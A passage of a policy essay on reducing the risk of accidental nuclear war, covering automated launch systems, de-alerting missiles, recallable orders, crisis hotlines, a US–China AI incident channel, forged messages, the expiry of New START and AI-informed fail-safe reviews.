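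The experiments tested a threat to use nuclear weapons first, in support of an invasion. Such a threat is hard to believe, so automation can add a lot of credibility. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already much easier to believe. The results are therefore better evidence that an aggressor might be tempted to automate than that a country needs automation to deter a nuclear attack.

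Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the automated system was on. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the system's status would be extremely hard to verify, because no government is likely to share the code. A government could also falsely claim to have such a system, gaining some of the benefit without the risk of a malfunction.

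Schwartz and Horowitz firmly oppose automating launches. They warn of malfunctions, hacking and software that nobody fully understands, and point to the automated trading that helped wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars in minutes in 2010. Their 2025 paper also cites war games in which some teams could hack an opponent's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 percent of those teams launched a nuclear attack. In the Estonia scenario, a false alarm could start a nuclear war even if NATO had stayed out of the fighting. Automation makes the threat more believable because no person can refuse to launch, but it also removes someone who might recognize a false alarm.

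To discourage automation, they recommend forces that can survive a first strike, sanctions on countries that build automated launch systems, and a binding international ban that each country also writes into its own law. They concede that compliance may be impossible to verify. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that automation might appeal to weaker states that are falling behind, so some nuclear powers might not comply with a ban.

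## Delays built into weapons and into contacts between rivals

A president can cancel a waiting rule in seconds. De-alerting, which means changing weapons or procedures so that a launch takes longer, is harder to reverse in a panic if doing so requires physical work. Rival governments can also exchange information that exposes a false alarm sooner.

### Taking missiles off alert

Phillips lists several ways to slow the launch of a land-based missile. The times below are rough estimates of how long it would take to ready the first missile. Engineers could lengthen or shorten the delay from most of these methods.

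| Change | What crews must do to reverse it | Time to ready the first missile | How a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin open a switch | Reach the switch and remove the pin | Hours | Inspect the silo |
| Pile earth and rocks on the silo lid | Bring heavy machinery | Hours to a day | Satellite photographs |
| Drain the hydraulic fluid that raises the lid | Refill the machinery | Hours to a day | Inspect the silo |
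| Remove batteries, gyroscopes or guidance parts | Bring back the parts, refit and test them | A day or more | Inspect the missile and the parts store |
| Store warheads far from the missiles | Transport and refit the warheads | Days | Inspect the missiles and the depots |

Restoring the whole force would take much longer than restoring the first missile. If 20 crews could each restore two missiles a day, they would need ten days to restore 400 silo missiles, but the first 20 would be ready within half a day.

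Even the shortest of these delays would prevent a launch in response to a false missile warning. A land-based missile lands about 30 minutes after it is fired, so if crews needed three hours to remove a pin, the predicted impact time would pass long before they could launch. Longer delays help more with a fabricated report that an enemy is preparing to attack, because the report predicts no impact time and may take days to check.

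Each side would want proof that the other had made its missiles slower to launch. Satellites can photograph earth piled on a silo, but not a pin inside one. Phillips expects governments to demand inspectors near the launch sites, from neutral countries or perhaps from the adversary, which would make the armed forces worry about their secrets. He thinks submarines would be extremely difficult to include, because inspecting one at sea would reveal its position, and it survives by staying hidden.

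Deeper changes, such as removing warheads from missiles, are easier to verify because a missing warhead is more obvious than a pinned switch. But they would also make cheating more dangerous. If a country kept its warheads in a few depots, a rival could destroy them with a small number of secretly re-armed missiles.

Phillips also warns that a formal agreement could take years and still fail. Governments have moved faster without one. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and Mikhail Gorbachev responded by taking about 500 Soviet missiles off alert. This was easy for the United States because it already planned to retire the Minuteman IIs.

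Later presidents found it harder to take weapons off alert. George W. Bush campaigned in 2000 on removing as many weapons as possible from "hair-trigger status", but Burr notes that Congress had barred the executive branch since 1996 from de-alerting the missiles on its own. Barack Obama promised to work with Russia on the same goal, but his 2010 Nuclear Posture Review kept the existing posture, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Report*.

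### The race to restore readiness

The main objection to de-alerting is that both sides might race to reverse it in a crisis. A government that suspected its rival of secretly readying missiles would want to ready its own, which would give the rival a reason to hurry. The side that finished first might be tempted to strike while the other side's missiles were still unusable.

Christopher Ford, a former US arms control official, writes in New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear “De-Alerting” and Effective Decision Time* that people who hold this view generally dislike launching on warning but want to keep the option because they think it deters an attack. The Future of Life Institute, which wants silo missiles taken off high alert, reports that the race is the main reason officials give for keeping them on high alert, and calls the race a myth.

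In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Kristensen and McKinzie (2013) gave a more careful reply. They describe the present posture as "circular logic", in which forces are on alert because other forces are. Existing plans call for raising readiness in a crisis, so keeping missiles on alert does not prevent a race to raise it. They consider a race that takes three months "much preferable" to one that takes three hours, because it would give leaders time to think.

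A simple calculation supports longer delays. Suppose two rivals each have to restore 400 missiles at a steady rate. If this takes three months, a secret head start of one week gives one side a lead of about 31 missiles. If it takes three hours, a head start of 14 minutes gives the same lead. Inspectors might well notice cheating within a week, but they are unlikely to notice it within 14 minutes.

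The more the 31 missiles could destroy, the more tempting that lead would be. They could do little against 400 scattered silos or submarines at sea, but they might destroy most of a country's warheads if these were kept in a few depots. The reply is therefore convincing for the United States and Russia as long as each keeps enough submarines safe at sea, but weaker for a country without such a reserve. Phillips adds that both sides would need equal delays, because missiles are vulnerable while crews are restoring them.

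A race to return missiles to alert could do harm even if nobody struck first, because both sides' missiles would then be ready to launch during a crisis, when leaders are most likely to believe a false alarm. De-alerting therefore protects best in calm periods and early in a crisis. A standing order to wait for a nuclear explosion before launching avoids the race, since the missiles stay ready, but leaders could drop it more easily in a crisis. A government could adopt both measures.

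### Orders that someone can stop

Bombers let leaders act on a warning without committing themselves to an attack. Burr writes that in 1958 President Eisenhower approved "Positive Control", a system that let leaders send armed bombers toward the Soviet Union on an uncertain warning. The crews would circle at set points in the Arctic until they received an order to attack or return.

A long-range missile cannot be recalled after launch. Its motors burn for only the first few minutes, and then the warheads coast toward their targets. A radio command could at most destroy or disarm them. Test missiles carry equipment for this in case they go off course, but missiles on alert do not. If they did, an enemy who learned the codes could fake the command and stop a genuine retaliation. An enemy could also jam the signal when a president wanted to cancel a launch.

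In 1960 the planning board of the U.S. National Security Council questioned whether the United States should ever launch "irrecallable" missiles on a warning alone. It wanted a dependable alarm that would report actual nuclear explosions.

An order can be recalled only if the next message gets through. On 24 November 1961, according to Phillips, Strategic Air Command (SAC) lost all contact with NORAD and with the three main warning radars. It ordered bomber crews to start their engines and wait. A former maintenance technician at a base in Plattsburgh, New York, told Phillips long afterwards that crews there had first received the code to take off and bomb their targets. The corrected code arrived before any aircraft left. This is one man's memory, but it shows why it would be safer for an order to lapse unless someone confirms it than to stand unless someone cancels it.

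A leader can also order preparations without ordering a launch, as the Soviet preliminary command did. Phillips suggests a similar system for the United States. Crews would prepare as soon as a conference judged that a warning might be real, but would launch only after a report of a nuclear explosion. Preparing early would save little time for silo missiles, whose crews need only about two minutes in Blair's timeline. It would help more if the early order also moved the president's successors to safety and opened spare communication lines.

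Some planners might want an early order to take effect automatically if the president fell silent. An attacker then couldn't prevent retaliation by killing the president, but a broken communications line could start a war. In 1961, a small fire at a relay station in Colorado cut the Strategic Air Command's supposedly independent lines, all of which ran through that station.

### Evidence from outside the warning system

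SAC ended the 1961 alert by checking with another source, a bomber flying near the warning radar at Thule, Greenland. SAC radioed the crew, who contacted the station and reported that there had been no attack.

Outside evidence helps most when officers can get it immediately. In the earlier model, officers take eight minutes on average to expose a fabricated alarm, so 42 percent of such alarms would go unexposed through the seven-minute window in Blair's timeline. Another independent source that was available immediately and worked just as fast would cut that share to 17 percent. If officers needed five minutes to reach the source, the share would fall only to 32 percent.

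Advance notice of missile tests helps warning crews recognize a launch as a test. In a 1988 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised at least 24 hours' notice of any test of a long-range land-based or submarine missile, including the planned date, launch area and impact area. Crews can compare a launch with the notice only if it reaches them, and Norway's notice of its 1995 rocket launch probably didn't reach Russian warning crews. Crews should also dismiss only launches that match the announced place, time and direction, because an attacker could announce a test to hide a strike.

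Sharing live warning data would go further. Around New Year 2000, American and Russian officers showed that this could work when they sat side by side at a temporary center in Colorado, because both governments feared that computer date errors might cause false warnings. That June, Presidents Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to open a Joint Data Exchange Center in Moscow, where officers from both countries would work together and share data on missile and space launches. The two governments then argued over taxes and legal liability, and the center never opened.

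The center might have helped Russia more than the United States. Phillips, writing after the Cold War, thought gaps in Russia's satellite coverage left it relying on a single kind of sensor much of the time. American data could have filled those gaps, but Russia would have been trusting the United States, its most likely attacker, to report its own attack. Shared data would be more useful for identifying launches by other countries or explaining a test or accident that neither side wanted to hide.

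The same problem limits hotlines. The William J. Perry Project's *nuclear miscalculation* warns that when rivals close their communication channels, it becomes very hard to tell what a launch was for, or even whether one happened. An open line would help, but a simple denial is weak evidence because an attacker would also deny attacking. Suppose an innocent government would deny an attack 99 percent of the time and an attacking government 90 percent of the time. In the earlier crisis example, a denial would lower the chance of attack only from 91 to 90 percent.

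A message from a rival is worth much more if it includes details that officers can check. If Russia reported that one missile had left a named base by accident and would fall in the sea in ten minutes, American officers could check the claim using radar. The caller would also have to reach someone in time, and rivals do not always answer. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary.

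### The US–China channel for AI incidents

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House used nearly the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but called AI "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it.

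EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. As of 17 November, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A channel like this might not have helped with the false report about the Chinese ship. American officials did not know that a chatbot had made the mistake until just before the planned operation, so they had no AI incident to report. They could have asked China about the cargo, but that would have revealed their suspicions, and they might not have believed the answer. The channel would be more useful after a mistake, for example to explain why aircraft had taken off.

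Xinhua also reports that the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter more for missile warning, especially if it included launch notifications. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that the two governments need a habit of talking before an emergency. Officers who have used a line for routine matters are more likely to answer it in a crisis and to notice when a message looks wrong.

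### Forged messages

An attacker could try to fake a message on any of these channels. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 shows that even a familiar name and an apparently verified number can mislead. The Washington–Moscow hotline has always carried text, not voice, so a deepfaked voice would be useless there, but a forged text could still be dangerous if an attacker gained access to the line.

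Governments can make forgery much harder by exchanging secret keys in person before a crisis. The receiving side could then send a new random number with each request and require the other side to return it in a signed reply. Someone who had recorded an old message could not reuse it, because the number would be wrong. For the most serious messages, officers could also call back on a line that used different equipment and a different route.

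Like signatures on sensor data, these checks cannot show that a message is true. An official could unknowingly send a false AI-written report over a secure line, so messages between governments need the same AI labels and attached evidence as intelligence reports. An attacker who could not forge messages might still block them, so officers should not treat a silent hotline as strong evidence of attack. Routine test messages also need a format that nobody could mistake for a warning, unlike the test messages NORAD was sending in June 1980.

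### What remains of US–Russian arms control

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep observing the treaty's main limits for another year, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Days after the expiry, Russia said it would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (Wolf 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*), but this is a political promise without inspections to verify it.

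The treaty also provided for reporting, verification and measures to reduce risk. It was the last agreement limiting the two countries' nuclear forces. RUSI's *New START Expiry* (2026) calls it the last remaining piece of arms control infrastructure between them, but the hotline and the 1988 agreement on launch notifications are separate and did not expire with it. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send the notifications.

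The loss of inspections makes de-alerting harder, because the two countries would have to rebuild a system for checking each other's missiles. It has less effect on hotlines and launch notifications, which need no agreed limit on weapons. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) urges both countries to work to reduce risk without waiting for a treaty. It warns that they could deploy hundreds more weapons within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years.

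Talks on a replacement had not begun by late September. The Kremlin's spokesman said they should have started "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In a declaration published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

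The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that the declaration contains no steps for managing those risks. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits. The Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) estimates that China has more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for Russia and the United States. Launch notifications would be an easier place to start, since a country can announce a test launch without revealing or reducing its arsenal.

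### Fail-safe reviews

A government can also look for dangerous weaknesses through a fail-safe review, in which independent experts examine its nuclear weapons and related systems for ways someone could use a weapon by accident, by mistake or without authority. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *U.S. Nuclear Policies for a Safer World* stresses that each country can do this without a rival's agreement. The initiative, a nonprofit in Washington, has promoted such reviews with three partner networks since March 2020, according to Berghofer (2025).

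The United States completed a fail-safe review in 2024, and Congress received a briefing on it, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. The European Leadership Network's *Global Nuclear Fail-Safe* reports that the law required the defense secretary to set up this independent study of how safe, secure and reliable the country's nuclear weapons and supporting systems were. The initiative and its partners have also held workshops with experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan, though workshops are much more limited than a review with access to secret systems.

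In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* called for "AI-informed" reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that earlier reviews may have relied on outdated assumptions that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment remains central and that engineers can adequately test new technology. She wants governments to find out where AI is already in use, including in intelligence analysis and decision support outside the command system.

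That wider scope is sensible because a review limited to launch systems would have missed the false report about the Chinese ship, which began with an analyst and a chatbot rather than a warning sensor. Reviewers should trace how an AI-written claim could reach the officers who rate a missile warning, and whether the claim could appear to come from several independent sources.

Reviewers could also run an exercise in which they give officers a fabricated warning and time how long the officers take to expose it, with and without AI advice. The measured times would replace the invented eight-minute average in the earlier model, although officers who expected a test might be more suspicious than usual. The exercise would have to run on separate equipment, because attack simulations run on live systems caused the false alarms of 1978 and 1979.

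A secret review can lead a government to fix its own systems, but does little to reassure a rival. Governments could publish the questions they asked and the kinds of changes they made without revealing the weaknesses they found. They could also warn each other about general hazards, such as a type of AI error that affects software both sides use.
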